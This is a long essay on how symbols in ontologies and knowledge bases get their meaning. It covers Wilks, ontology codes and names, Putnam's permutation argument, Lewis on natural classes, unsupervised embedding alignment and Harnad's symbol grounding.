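The cost argument doesn't cover every case. German has separate words for a tree (*Baum*), wood as a material (*Holz*) and a forest (*Wald*), while Danish and French divide these meanings differently. Nirenburg and Raskin are sure that the right ontology has three concepts, which happen to match the German words, and say that their whole team shares this intuition. They admit that they don't know what their certainty is based on. Agreement within a team makes its decisions repeatable, but people outside the team have no way to look up the intuition behind them.

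Nirenburg and Raskin also doubt that anyone can remove all ambiguity from a system. If the ontology has finer concepts, each word in the dictionary maps to more of them, so the program that analyses text has more concepts to choose between. In their view, the total amount of ambiguity stays about the same for a given level of detail, and builders only decide where to deal with it. McShane (2005) calls the representations in OntoSem, another system that uses an ontology to represent the meaning of texts, "unambiguous, language-neutral", but Nirenburg and Raskin's argument supports a weaker claim.

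Wilks's practice was fairly similar to theirs. He considered his semantic primitives ambiguous but, according to Spärck Jones, held that the complex formulas he built from them were not. If so, a symbol that looks like an ambiguous word can still contribute unambiguously to the structure around it.

### Predicates that drift

A predicate's sense can also change over time. Wilks reports that this happened in Cyc and calls it "predicate drift", comparing it to the way people still "dial" numbers on telephones that have no dials. He gives no examples or count of Cyc predicates that drifted, so it is unclear how serious the problem was.

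The meaning of a formal symbol can drift even when the rules that use it stay the same. Suppose that in 1985 somebody writes a rule that every TELEPHONE has a fixed location. Twenty years later a colleague adds Mary's mobile to the TELEPHONE set, and the program concludes that the mobile has a fixed location. This is the same mistake as the one about milk, but it is harder to spot because the old rule was sensible when its author wrote it.

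Building ontologies from text, as Wilks wanted, might help. Wilks and Brewster argue in *Natural language processing as a foundation of the semantic web* that processing text is the only way to reach a defensible notion of meaning for the higher-level concepts. A program that kept rebuilding TELEPHONE from recent text would follow changes in usage. That suits a search engine, but it is a drawback in a hospital database, where a diagnosis from 1995 should still mean in 2025 what it meant when the doctor entered it. Sowa (2006), in *A Dynamic Theory of Ontology*, proposes an evolving collection of formal theories, with mappings to the informal vocabularies of natural languages. The two telephone authors could then have had different symbols that mapped to the same English word, provided somebody noticed that they needed them.

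### Codes instead of names

As a different precaution, many large ontologies identify their concepts by codes that don't look like words. The Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do, uses GO:0006915 for apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. Wikidata, a public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, uses Q144 for the dog. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, uses 22298006 for a heart attack.

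The designers of these systems prefer codes for practical reasons. Specialists change their terminology, and if a name is also the identifier, every record that contains the old name must change too. With a code, the editors can correct the name and leave the records alone. Codes also suit an ontology with users in many countries. Q144 has labels in English, German and many other languages, and none of them has to be the official one. The Gene Ontology's editors also have a rule that if they change a definition so much that the term means something else, they should retire the number and issue a new one.

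All three systems still explain their codes in words. The Gene Ontology gives each term a name and a written definition. Wikidata has labels and short descriptions, although volunteers haven't filled in all of them. SNOMED CT gives each concept a full name that ends with its general type, such as "disorder" or "procedure", and adds a longer definition for some. As Jessica Talisman describes in *Language is the Bridge*, a class called c_47291 with no label or comment may be valid, but people can't act on any information the ontology contains about it.

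A code of this sort is a gensym with a gloss, and it fits badly into Wilks's choice between a word and an empty token. No one reads Q144 as an English word, yet anyone can look up what it stands for. Wilks could answer that they do so by reading the gloss, which is in a natural language. That is true, and it supports the understanding claim. But a gloss can be as long as it needs to be. The word "leg" alone could refer to part of a table, an animal or a journey, and the builders can use a definition to specify which one they mean. Definitions can be ambiguous too, but an editor who notices an ambiguity can add a sentence to resolve it.

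The meaning of a code can still drift. FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genes, gives each gene an identifier and links it to a stretch of the fly's DNA. Wilks, who describes himself as a nonexpert here, says that biologists keep discovering new regions near a gene that help to control it, and then have to revise the stretch of DNA. They still talk about what the gene *rutabaga* does, even if they know that the referent of its identifier has changed several times in a decade. Because scientists themselves keep changing the referent, Wilks uses this case against the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who thought that scientists could keep the meanings of terms fixed. According to Putnam, scientists know what "molybdenum" means because only they can tell it from aluminium.

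Whether the identifier's meaning has changed depends on what it names. If it names an exact sequence of DNA, each revision changes what it refers to. If it names a gene whose boundaries are still uncertain, biologists have learned more about the same gene, just as someone can discover a breed of dog that doesn't bark without changing what "dog" refers to. In either case, reading the identifier as an English word did not change its referent.

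The gene name *rutabaga* is also a problem for Wilks. Geneticists always read it as the ordinary English word for a root vegetable, but as far as anyone knows, none of them has ever concluded that the gene has a vegetable's properties. So people can read a symbol as a word without importing the word's senses, if the ordinary sense is so far off that they never consider it. DRINK and LEG are more likely to mislead because the wrong sense is close to the right one.

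### A silver cup

Codes are useful when many people need to refer to the same thing. *What's new about the Semantic Web?* (Spärck Jones, 2004) gives an example where they would be much less useful, an auction catalogue entry for "A Charles II parcel-gilt cagework cup, circa 1670". The entry also describes a pierced "sleeve" of "scrolling" flowers and foliage with various birds. A program can easily record that the object is a cup. But Spärck Jones, whose position Wilks sums up as "words stand for themselves", thought that nobody could break the rest down into an unambiguous formal equivalent, even though it uses specialised terms. She thought that people who want the content should search for the words themselves.

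Spärck Jones draws her evidence from the history of libraries. Early classification schemes normally put each book in one class, so that a search could move up from a narrow class to a broader one. Later indexers combined concept labels to describe papers, then turned to subject headings, and modern search programs mostly match and weight words from the text. Each change made it harder to draw inferences, but the newer methods had wider uses and worked better, and she argues that this can't be an accident.

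It is good evidence about searching for documents. But she says that task demands little of the program, because a person will read whatever it finds. A program that has to decide whether a shop needs a licence can't rely on a person to do that reading. She also says she doesn't object to specialised ontologies, only to the idea that an ontology could serve the whole web better than natural language does.

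Wilks only partly agrees with her. He thinks the cup may belong to a special class, since dictionaries, translations and summaries routinely put content into other words. He accepts that one could number every concept in the catalogue entry, but says this would save nothing. For example, a cataloguer could create SLEEVE-17, with the gloss "pierced silver casing around the body of a cup", but few other entries would use it, and the catalogue already has a word for the casing.

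He finds a similar reliance on words in biochemistry. The biologist Toni Kazic discusses an enzyme in KEGG, a standard set of maps of chemical reactions, that catalyses two reactions its class of enzyme should not be able to catalyse. According to a comment on the map, it can behave like a different enzyme under some circumstances. Kazic also objects that translating such knowledge into RDF, a Semantic Web notation made of three-part statements, forces people to specify things they may not know, such as whether molecules bind in a random or a fixed order. That objection applies mostly to RDF, since in first-order logic one can write "random or sequential" without settling which, much as the puzzle about the green block leaves open the colour of the middle one. The comment about "some circumstances" is harder to replace, because a formal rule would have to specify the circumstances.

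### What people put in the names

Mellish and Sun (2005), in *The Semantic Web as a Linguistic Resource*, studied how often ontology builders use natural-language names. They used Google to collect 882 files in OWL, a standard language for writing ontologies, leaving out ontologies about language itself. Their program split each name wherever it found a capital letter, an underscore or a number, then looked up the pieces in WordNet, a database of English words. For instance, it analysed PostgraduatePhD as two nouns.

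The files contained 37,260 class names, which stand for categories such as Leg. Of these, 72% ended in a noun that the program recognised, and 30% consisted entirely of nouns, with up to seven in a row. Only 14% contained no recognised word. One class was named "Muscle Layer of Secondary Duct of Left Coagulating Gland", with underscores between the words. Of the 1,354 property names, which stand for relations, 65% began with a verb and 3% contained no recognised word.

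Some of these figures are rough. When a word in a class name could be either a noun or a verb, the program counted it as a noun, which inflates the 72%. The 14% includes abbreviations and any words missing from WordNet, so the share of deliberate codes was probably lower. The sample was also limited to files that Google returned in about 2005. But it is clear enough that most builders in this sample named things in English, regardless of what the theory said about formal objects.

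The result describes the builders' habits and does not show that their programs use the English. Mellish and Sun accept that a program would make the same inferences if Leg were named C40274, but they worry about how the English name affects people. The axioms for Leg, meaning the formal sentences about it, capture only a tiny part of what "leg" means. A builder who sees the name may feel that the rest is already there, and so may leave out axioms that seem too obvious to write down. A program needs those axioms, and so may a colleague who speaks another language. Mellish and Sun connect this with McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics.

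They also wrote a program that does read the names, and uses them to describe an ontology in ordinary sentences. When an axiom restricts the property hasProducer to members of the class French, the program can write "has a producer who is French". It looks up the parts of the names in WordNet, so it does compare labels with English words, which Nirenburg and Raskin say a computer does not do. It can also misread the names, since Mellish and Sun point out that a property called "contains" might mean that X contains Y or that Y contains X, and that a word with an unusual technical sense could mislead such a program. If the ontology's builders had used codes without labels, every axiom would remain, but the program would have no words for its sentences.

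Nirenburg and Raskin argued that a computer could not confuse a concept with a word because nobody had yet built one that understood language, which left open the possibility that a later computer could. A language model given an ontology has already learned a great deal about how people use the word "leg". This can help it fill in what the axioms leave out, and Talisman considers labels essential in ontologies meant for language models. But a model that has learned the senses of "drink" can also pick the wrong one. Nirenburg and Raskin's argument still holds for a program that only matches symbols, such as the one that reasoned about Fido.

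Wilks is largely right that the people who write, extend and check an ontology bring the senses of English words to its predicates, but he goes too far when he says that the predicates are therefore words. An English speaker who hears that milk is a drink, and that shops need a licence to sell drink, will not conclude that shops need a licence to sell milk. A program that represents both statements with the symbol DRINK will derive that conclusion, because the symbol has no senses to choose between. It will keep doing so until somebody notices and gives the two senses different symbols.

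## Whether logical structure alone can give a symbol its meaning

The program that drew a false conclusion about milk would have done the same with any other name in place of DRINK. Many people who build knowledge bases conclude from this that names are a convenience for readers, and that a symbol gets its meaning from the sentences it occurs in. If they are right, Wilks's choice between a word and an empty token leaves out an option. G0034 could mean dog, without anyone reading it as "dog", because it has the logical connections a symbol for dogs should have.

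### Axioms instead of names

In the message that called for unique definitions, Pease wrote that it makes no difference to a computer whether a term is "Action" or "Foo" as long as the axioms are the same. Cycorp, the company that built Cyc, took a similar view in *MELD features* (1998), a guide to a logical language for Cyc and related knowledge bases. According to the guide, the names of constants "mean nothing to MELD", and the concept green could just as well be named Verde or EMRG.

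Cycorp defines the meaning of a constant as all the sentences in the knowledge base that involve it. People type in some of these sentences, and the program infers others. Since the program never finds every inference, Cycorp accepts that it works with partial definitions nearly all the time. It also warns people not to guess a constant's meaning from its name. A constant called Function could stand for mathematical functions, bodily functions, roles in a company or the English word, and a reader has to look at the sentences about it to find out which.

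Five sentences do little to fix the meanings of their symbols in this way. Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969, proposed a far larger set in his "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978 and returned to the idea in a second manifesto in 1985. He wanted AI researchers to write down in logic what ordinary people know about the physical world, such as how liquids behave, what supports what, and what it means for one thing to be inside another. One of his requirements was density, a high ratio of facts to concepts. Without it, he argued, the axioms would not fix the meanings of their tokens.

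A single axiom about ON shows the problem:

```
for all x, y: if ON(x, y) then not ON(y, x)
```

Suppose we write the axiom that if x is ON y, then y is not ON x, intending ON to describe a cup on a table. The axiom is equally true if ON means "is older than" or "weighs more than". We could add that if x is ON y and somebody REMOVES y, then x FALLS. This rules out "is older than", because a cup doesn't fall when somebody removes a younger cup. But it does so only if REMOVES and FALLS have their usual meanings, and they are symbols too. Hayes hoped that a large enough body of axioms would restrict the meanings of all its symbols together. He suggested that a committee divide the work, with each member formalising one cluster of related concepts, but the committee never met.

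### Counting the rival readings

A smaller example shows how extra sentences rule out readings. Here are four sentences about two dogs and two cats, with a gensym version beside them:

```
DOG(a)   DOG(b)        G0034(G0051)   G0034(G0052)
CAT(c)   CAT(d)        G0035(G0053)   G0035(G0054)
```

A reader trying to match the symbols on the right to those on the left could pair the two predicates and four constants in 48 ways, but only 8 of these turn the sentences on the right into the sentences on the left. G0034 can be either DOG or CAT, which gives 2 possibilities. In either case, G0034's two constants can be matched to that predicate's constants in 2 ways, and G0035's two constants can be matched to the other predicate's constants in 2 ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

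Adding CHASES(a, c) on the left and G0036(G0051, G0053) on the right reduces the 8 pairings to 1, provided the order of the arguments stays the same. G0036 has to be CHASES, since no other predicate takes two arguments. G0051 then has to be a and G0053 has to be c, which makes G0034 DOG and G0035 CAT and leaves b and d for the remaining constants.

Adding sentences doesn't always reduce the number of pairings that fit. If the author also adds CHASES(b, d) and its counterpart, the two pairs of dog and cat become interchangeable, and 2 pairings fit. Asymmetry rules out rival pairings, and a knowledge base can be dense in Hayes's sense and still be symmetrical. (Density is also hard to measure, because an author can join any two facts with "and" and count them as one.) Still, what people know about dogs and cats is full of asymmetries, so few pairings would fit a large and varied knowledge base.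 Someone who had both versions could probably recover every name, but they would do so by comparing the gensyms with a version they can already read.

### Understanding from the inside

Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, argues that relations among symbols can be enough to give them meaning, even if nobody compares them for the system. He is answering the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room who understands no Chinese but produces good Chinese replies by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle concluded from this that manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them.

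Rapaport calls his theory syntactic semantics. Syntax is usually the study of relations among symbols, and semantics the study of relations between symbols and what they stand for. He proposes that a system treat symbols and its internal representations of the things they stand for as one set. The relation between a symbol and its meaning is then a relation within that set, so a program can handle it like any other. His example comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who suggests that people store numbers as words, as Arabic numerals and as positions on a mental number line. The number line gives the words and numerals an interpretation, and all three are patterns in the same neurons.

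Rapaport also holds that people understand one system through another that they already understand. This chain can't go on forever, so some system has to be understandable by itself. His example is a pupil who solves equations by following rules for moving the symbols, without picturing the two sides as a balance.

Rapaport recognises that Harnad's dictionary objection applies here, since a set of symbols connected only to one another seems closed. He replies that the brain is closed in the same way, because everything people get from the outside world reaches them as neurons firing, and a description of the firing is purely syntactic. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a system must step outside itself to understand. But things in the world, such as dogs, cause the firing, and a critic can say that these causes supply the meaning even if the brain has no separate access to them.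 Rapaport accepts that the causes exist but denies that they matter for understanding from the first-person point of view.

The atomists object that people with different beliefs would mean different things by "dog". This objection also applies to his theory and to Cycorp's definition, since every new sentence about a constant would change what the constant means. Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, accepts that no two people mean exactly the same thing. He thinks they can still communicate because small misunderstandings are harmless and people can resolve larger ones by talking. A physicist and her four-year-old have very different concepts of electricity, but she can still use the word to warn the child about shocks.

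Talking doesn't uncover every mismatch in meaning. Rapaport retells a story from the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure that puzzled them. De Bruijn thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, because everything they said made sense as lattice theory. He told them the solution in those terms, and they understood it as chemistry. Rapaport concedes that he can't rule out such "crazy interpretations", but he considers them irrelevant in practice because a difference that mattered would eventually show up in the conversation.

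The story supports the view that inference can depend on structure alone. De Bruijn solved a problem about molecules without knowing that it was about molecules, because the same reasoning applied to the subject he had in mind. But he was wrong about what the chemists were discussing, and he could not have been wrong about that if their words had meant nothing beyond their place in a structure.

### Newman's objection

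The mathematician Max Newman had found the underlying difficulty in 1928, in a paper on Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their experience. They can know that things exist whose relations form a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are. Newman pointed out that this is hardly any knowledge. Any list of ordered pairs counts as a relation in logic, so as long as there are enough objects, some relation with the required pattern must exist.

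If the predicates in the sentences about dogs and cats mean nothing beyond their place in the structure, the sentences mean only that there are two sets with no member in common and a relation, that each set has at least two members, and that a member of the first set has the relation to a member of the second. Any four teaspoons make this true, because we can put two in each set and let the relation hold only from one spoon in the first set to one in the second. The sentences therefore mean only that at least four things exist. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

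CHASES does stand for chasing, not for some arbitrary list of pairs, but anyone who gives this as a response has gone beyond structure. Structural correspondence can still be a real discovery if researchers specify the relation in advance. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) takes this approach when it compares language models' representations of words with brain scans of people exposed to language. It answers Newman by noting that the relation is the same on both sides, a remedy he had suggested himself. The answer works because two sets of measurements can easily fail to agree on a given relation. But their agreement concerns how one set of representations resembles another, and Newman asked how either of them relates to the world.

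### Putnam's permutations

Hilary Putnam's "Models and Reality" (1980) turned the difficulty into a general argument about reference, using a theorem by the logicians Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem. The theorem implies that if the sentences of a first-order knowledge base are consistent, they are true on some interpretation in which every object is a whole number. Hayes's axioms about liquids, if consistent, would therefore also have been true of numbers, no matter how many axioms his committee had written.

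A simpler version, which Putnam gave in his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), keeps the original objects and shuffles them. Let a and b name the dogs Fido and Rover, let c and d name the cats Felix and Tom, and suppose that Fido chases Felix and there is no other chasing. The table shows this interpretation and two others:

| Symbol | Intended | Shuffled | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Fido | Rover | Felix |
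| b | Rover | Felix | Tom |
| c | Felix | Tom | Fido |
| d | Tom | Fido | Rover |
| DOG | Fido, Rover | Rover, Felix | Felix, Tom |
| CAT | Felix, Tom | Tom, Fido | Fido, Rover |
| CHASES | (Fido, Felix) | (Rover, Tom) | (Felix, Fido) |

The shuffled interpretation replaces Fido with Rover, Rover with Felix, Felix with Tom and Tom with Fido, both in what the names refer to and in the sets for the predicates. DOG(a) is still true, because a now names Rover and Rover is in the new set for DOG. CHASES(a, c) is true because the pair (Rover, Tom) is in the new set for CHASES. But the new set for DOG contains one dog and one cat.

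This works for any sentence in the vocabulary, because a constant's new object belongs to a predicate's new set exactly when its old object belonged to the old set, and "for all" still ranges over the same four animals. There are 24 ways to rearrange four animals, so exactly the same sentences are true on 24 interpretations. Adding a sentence about chasing reduced 8 pairings to 1 when the reader was comparing two sets of sentences, but it can't rule out any of the 24 interpretations when the reader is comparing sentences with animals.

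The shuffle can be made to work even if the facts change, for example if Rover begins to chase Tom. Putnam showed how with the sentence "A cat is on a mat", by letting the reference of its words depend on the situation. If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words keep their ordinary reference. If no cat is on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, since no cherry is ever on a quark. The sentence is then true in exactly the situations where it is true in ordinary English. But in the actual world, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" refers to cherries.

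### Eligible meanings

"Cat" doesn't refer to cherries, so something must rule out such readings. In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), David Lewis proposed that some classes of things are more natural than others, which makes them more eligible for words to refer to. Dogs share an ancestry and an anatomy. Rover and Felix share much less that Fido and Tom lack, so the class containing only Rover and Felix is a poor candidate for the meaning of DOG. On Lewis's account, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines making people's beliefs true with assigning natural classes to their words.

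This rules out the shuffled interpretation but not the swapped one, in which DOG covers the cats and CAT covers the dogs, since these classes are equally natural. The pair for CHASES is (Felix, Fido), which fits "is chased by", and that seems about as natural a relation as chasing. The five sentences are still true, because they now mean that Felix and Tom are cats, Fido and Rover are dogs, and Fido chases Felix. Eligibility has to be combined with further axioms, about barking and claws for example, which make it harder to assign natural classes to the wrong symbols. Structure and eligibility together may well exclude rival interpretations that neither could exclude alone.

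Putnam had already answered a similar proposal, that causal links fix what words refer to, by calling it "just more theory". The same answer applies here. If someone adds a sentence to the knowledge base stating that DOG refers to a natural class, NATURAL and REFERS are two more symbols, and a permuted interpretation can assign them sets that make the new sentence true as well.

Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint with a statement of it. The proposal requires an interpretation to assign natural classes, not to make the sentence "DOG refers to a natural class" true. Lewis seems right, since a lock limits which keys will open it without containing a description of them. But it remains doubtful that classes have a natural ranking that extends from quarks to dogs, and unclear why such a ranking should constrain what people mean.

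If Lewis's view is correct, a machine's symbol such as G0034 could mean dog even if nobody had ever given it a gloss, so the dependence claim would be false. But the symbol would get its meaning from the axioms and the natural classes together. Putnam's argument still refutes the idea that the axioms alone could give it that meaning.

### Matching two systems without a dictionary

Researchers can use neural networks to test the more modest idea that structure is enough to match the contents of one system with those of another. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a network assigns to a word or a longer text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The individual numbers are as uninformative as gensyms, and two networks can give the same text completely different lists. But the distances between embeddings may form a similar pattern in both networks.

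A pattern of distances can identify words the way CHASES(a, c) identified the constants. Suppose "dog" is 2 units from "wolf" and 5 from "piano", and "wolf" is 6 from "piano". If three Finnish words have the same three distances between them, only one way of pairing them with the English words fits. If all the distances were equal, all six possible pairings would fit.

In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues used this idea to translate words between languages without a dictionary. They took word embeddings that networks had learned separately from text in each language, and searched for a rotation that would align one set with the other. They trained a second network to distinguish the rotated vectors from the real ones, and adjusted the rotation to make that network misclassify them. They then refined the rotation using the word pairs that matched best.

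Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar for whole passages of text. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but knows neither the texts nor the encoder, the network that produced the vectors. The attacker can run a different encoder on any text. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from the unknown encoder into vectors of the known one, training on a million vectors from each, made from different passages. A competing network must be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, a vector translated there and back must return to where it started, and translation must preserve the distances between vectors. For one pair of encoders, the method matched 91% of passages correctly. Removing either the distance requirement or the round-trip requirement reduced this to zero.

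A match counts as correct if the translated vector is closer to the known encoder's vector for the same passage than to its vector for any other passage in the batch. The table shows the percentage of correct matches. It leaves out pairs of encoders that have the same underlying network, because those often match well without translation.

| Test material | Passages to choose from | Correct matches, worst to best pair |
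|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| Questions and answers, translated from CLIP | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |
| Questions and answers, translated into CLIP | 8,192 | 0% to 35% |

The results on familiar material are remarkable, since guessing would succeed once in 8,192 tries. The method is less reliable with specialised vocabulary and with CLIP, an encoder trained on images as well as text. It also needs a lot of data. It was right 81% of the time with 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, but only 1% of the time with 10,000. Training is unstable too, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair of encoders and kept the best result. A later paper, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), simplified the translation by using linear transformations.

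The attacker can learn from the translated vectors what the texts were about. Jha and colleagues compared translated vectors of medical records with the known encoder's vectors for disease names, and often found a correct diagnosis among the ten closest. They also turned translated vectors back into rough text. For the best pairs of encoders, an AI judge found that this text revealed something about the original in up to 80% of a sample of company emails.

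Text encoders all learn from human writing, which might explain why they agree. Matching text with images is a harder test. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) found that in many cases they could match image and language representations without any paired examples, and they used this to build an image classifier without any labelled images. But in *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that a standard matching method failed in 68 of 105 runs. They ran it five times on each of 21 pairs, which combined seven set-ups of image encoders with three text encoders. The encoders had learned from images alone or text alone, and none of the images used for matching had its caption among the texts.

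The method could give wrong matches a high score. In those cases it had found a reading that fitted well but was about something else, as de Bruijn had among the chemists. Yin and colleagues eliminated these failures by pooling all the image encoders into one space and all the text encoders into another before matching them. Every pair then aligned in all five runs. Even so, average accuracy at naming what was in a picture, over ten collections of images, rose only from 10.9% to 19.6%.

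Balestriero and LeCun (2026) explain part of this mathematically in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They study networks that learn to give similar vectors to inputs that belong together, such as two captions of one photograph. If the vectors are standardised so that they spread equally in every direction, their averages and covariances stay the same under any rotation, so these statistics can't show which rotation is correct. This is the same symmetry problem as in the dogs and cats example. Only finer detail in how the vectors are arranged can identify the correct rotation.

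Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, in idealised conditions, networks trained separately on images and on text will learn the same representation up to a rotation. Two of these conditions are that the images and texts come from the same underlying states of the world, and that the training pairs connect the same states. So the theorem assumes a shared world and derives the matching structure from it. It gives no way to work out from the structure which world the vectors are about.

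In one set of experiments, a text encoder trained on different descriptions of the same image matched well with an image encoder without paired examples. On average, 1.8% of the candidates ranked above the correct one. An encoder trained on the same texts to predict the next word failed in half its runs. However, earlier pairing contributed to the success. Most of the training texts came from a captioning program that processed the images with CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million images paired with text.

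These experiments weaken Wilks's claim that nobody can learn from a gensym what it represents. The observer who worked out what G0034 represents by watching a robot could see the dogs, but Jha and colleagues learned about diseases and emails from the vectors alone, without seeing the texts or the encoder. They could have learned nothing from a single vector, but a million vectors together have a structure that a person can use.

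They could use it because they already had an encoder whose inputs they could read, and because they knew that the stolen vectors came from English text. Ventris also needed outside knowledge to decipher Linear B. He made some progress by studying how the signs combined, but he also had to guess that some words were Cretan place names, and then use his knowledge of Greek. Linear A, an older Cretan script, has many of the same signs. Scholars can give them approximate sounds, but nobody can read the texts because they don't match any known language.

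The same limit applies to embeddings. If Jha and colleagues had aligned two unknown encoders, they could have perfectly matched the two sets of vectors without learning that either was related to email.

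## Whether contact with the world can give a symbol its meaning

If structure alone can't determine what a symbol means, a connection to the things the symbol is about might. Such a connection is usually called grounding when it doesn't go through other symbols.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn recommended something like this soon after McDermott published his renaming test. In *What has language to do with perception?* (1978), he cited the test to argue that a program without perception doesn't know what it is talking about, though its programmer does. He proposed connecting the symbols with perception and movement, and letting the system learn, so that a causal history would link its symbols to the world.

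### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols that a machine handles purely by their shape could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings that people read into them. Suppose you want to learn Chinese and have only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters you don't understand. Harnad thinks this is difficult but perhaps possible for someone who already has a language, because people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar. He thinks it is impossible to learn a first language this way, which is what a program that contains only symbols has to do. In a footnote he adds that it would be just as impossible with everything ever written in Chinese.

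If Harnad is right, Wilks was wrong to hold that meaning consists only of other words, because some words must get their meaning in another way. The same objection applies to the codes in ontologies. James Hendler, who was helping to build the Semantic Web, suggested by email that web addresses could anchor the meanings of its symbols. Harnad (2002) replied that this was "grounding symbols in symbols", and that "Syntactic Web" would be a more accurate name. *Symbol Grounding for the Semantic Web* (2007) calls ontologies "castles in the air" because nothing links them systematically to the things they represent.

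Harnad's own remedy starts with the senses. A horse casts a shape on a person's retina, and the brain forms a copy of that shape. The person can tell two horses apart by comparing their copies. But the copies alone aren't enough to identify an animal as a horse, because the shapes cast by horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. To identify a horse, the person also needs a detector that picks out the features that separate horses from anything they might be confused with. People learn most of their detectors from experience, and Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn them too.

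"Horse" can then name whatever the detector picks out. If the system also has a detector for stripes, it can define "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes". "Zebra" is then grounded through those two words, and the system could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

Harnad doesn't think a detector alone can give a symbol its meaning. A machine that produces "horse" whenever it sees a horse is only sorting things, and the name has no meaning until the machine can combine it with other names into statements. His remedy therefore needs logical structure as well as contact with the world. It applies only to models of the mind, and he sees no reason to demand more of a program that does its job with ungrounded symbols.

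### How few words need grounding

Harnad and several colleagues later worked out how many words a person would have to learn directly before a dictionary could supply the rest. Here is a dictionary with five words, where each line lists the main words in a definition:

```
zebra:   horse, stripe
horse:   hoof
hoof:    horse
stripe:  line
line:    stripe
```

No definition uses "zebra", so a learner can leave it until last. The other words form two circles of definitions, and the learner needs to know one word from each. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripe" by seeing horses and stripes can look up "hoof", "line" and then "zebra". Any of the four pairs with one word from each circle would work equally well, including "hoof" and "line".

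Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, applied this method to four English dictionaries. They repeatedly removed every word that no remaining definition used, until they could remove no more, and called what was left the kernel. Then they searched the kernel for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set found |
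|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain at most about 1.5% of the words. For the two larger dictionaries, the sets found are only close to the smallest possible size, because an exact search would have taken too long. Each dictionary also has a huge number of sets of the same size, so no particular word has to be in the learner's starting vocabulary.

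These numbers support Wilks more than Harnad's thought experiment suggests, since other words could in principle explain more than 98% of the dictionary. But they are optimistic, because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word, ignored word order, and left out words such as "if" and "not". A person who knew fewer than 373 words would still face at least one circle of definitions in the Cambridge dictionary that contained no word they knew. It doesn't follow that a person who knew the right 373 could learn the other 24,759 from their definitions, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to go on mixing definitions with experience throughout their lives.

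The method also cannot show that people learn the starting words through their senses. People tend to learn kernel words young and use them often, which fits the idea that these words come first. But most of the kernel is a core of closely connected words, which are on average no more concrete than words outside the kernel. If people had to learn the core through their senses, we would expect it to contain more words like "horse".

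### Two theories of content

A horse detector may also respond to a pantomime horse. If a symbol means whatever causes it, the detector's symbol means "horse or pantomime horse", and the detector is never wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the standard reply that nothing counts as a representation unless it can misrepresent. Smoke carries information about fire, but on its own it doesn't represent fire. Philosophers have therefore tried to say which causal connections give a symbol its meaning.

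Fodor's theory explains a symbol's meaning by how its causal connections depend on one another. Suppose dogs switch on the robot's symbol G0034, and a fox sometimes does too on a dark night because it looks like a dog. If dogs no longer switched on G0034, foxes wouldn't either. But if a better camera stopped foxes from switching it on, dogs still would. The foxes' effect therefore depends on the dogs' effect, but not the reverse. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. He concluded that such a symbol means dog and that the fox causes an error.

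Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske instead explained a state's meaning by what the state is for. In Millikan's theory, another part of the system, called the consumer, relies on the state to do its own job. The state means whatever must be true for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why the arrangement survived. Dretske's theory gives more weight to learning, and holds that a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning puts it in control of behaviour because it indicates that thing. Both theories allow for error, because a state can fail to do what it is for, just as a heart can fail to pump.

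The theories give different answers for three simple systems:

| System | Asymmetric dependence | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The metal strip is cold | The room is cold |
| Frog snapping at a fly | Something small and dark is moving | Food is there (Millikan) |
| Robot with G0034 | A dog, or something with a dog's outline | A dog, if the robot uses G0034 to deal with dogs |

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and switches on the heating. A cold room affects the strip only by cooling it, so on Fodor's test the bend is about the strip. On that test, the thermostat makes no mistake if someone holds an ice cube against the strip and the heating comes on. On the functional view, it does make a mistake, because its makers wanted it to respond to the room's temperature. But this function comes from the makers' purposes, which already have content,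 so the thermostat doesn't explain how content begins. It is also unclear whether the bend means "the room is cold" or "turn on the heating". Harnad would not call the bend a symbol, because although people can describe a thermostat as following a rule, it contains no statement of the rule that it could combine with other statements.

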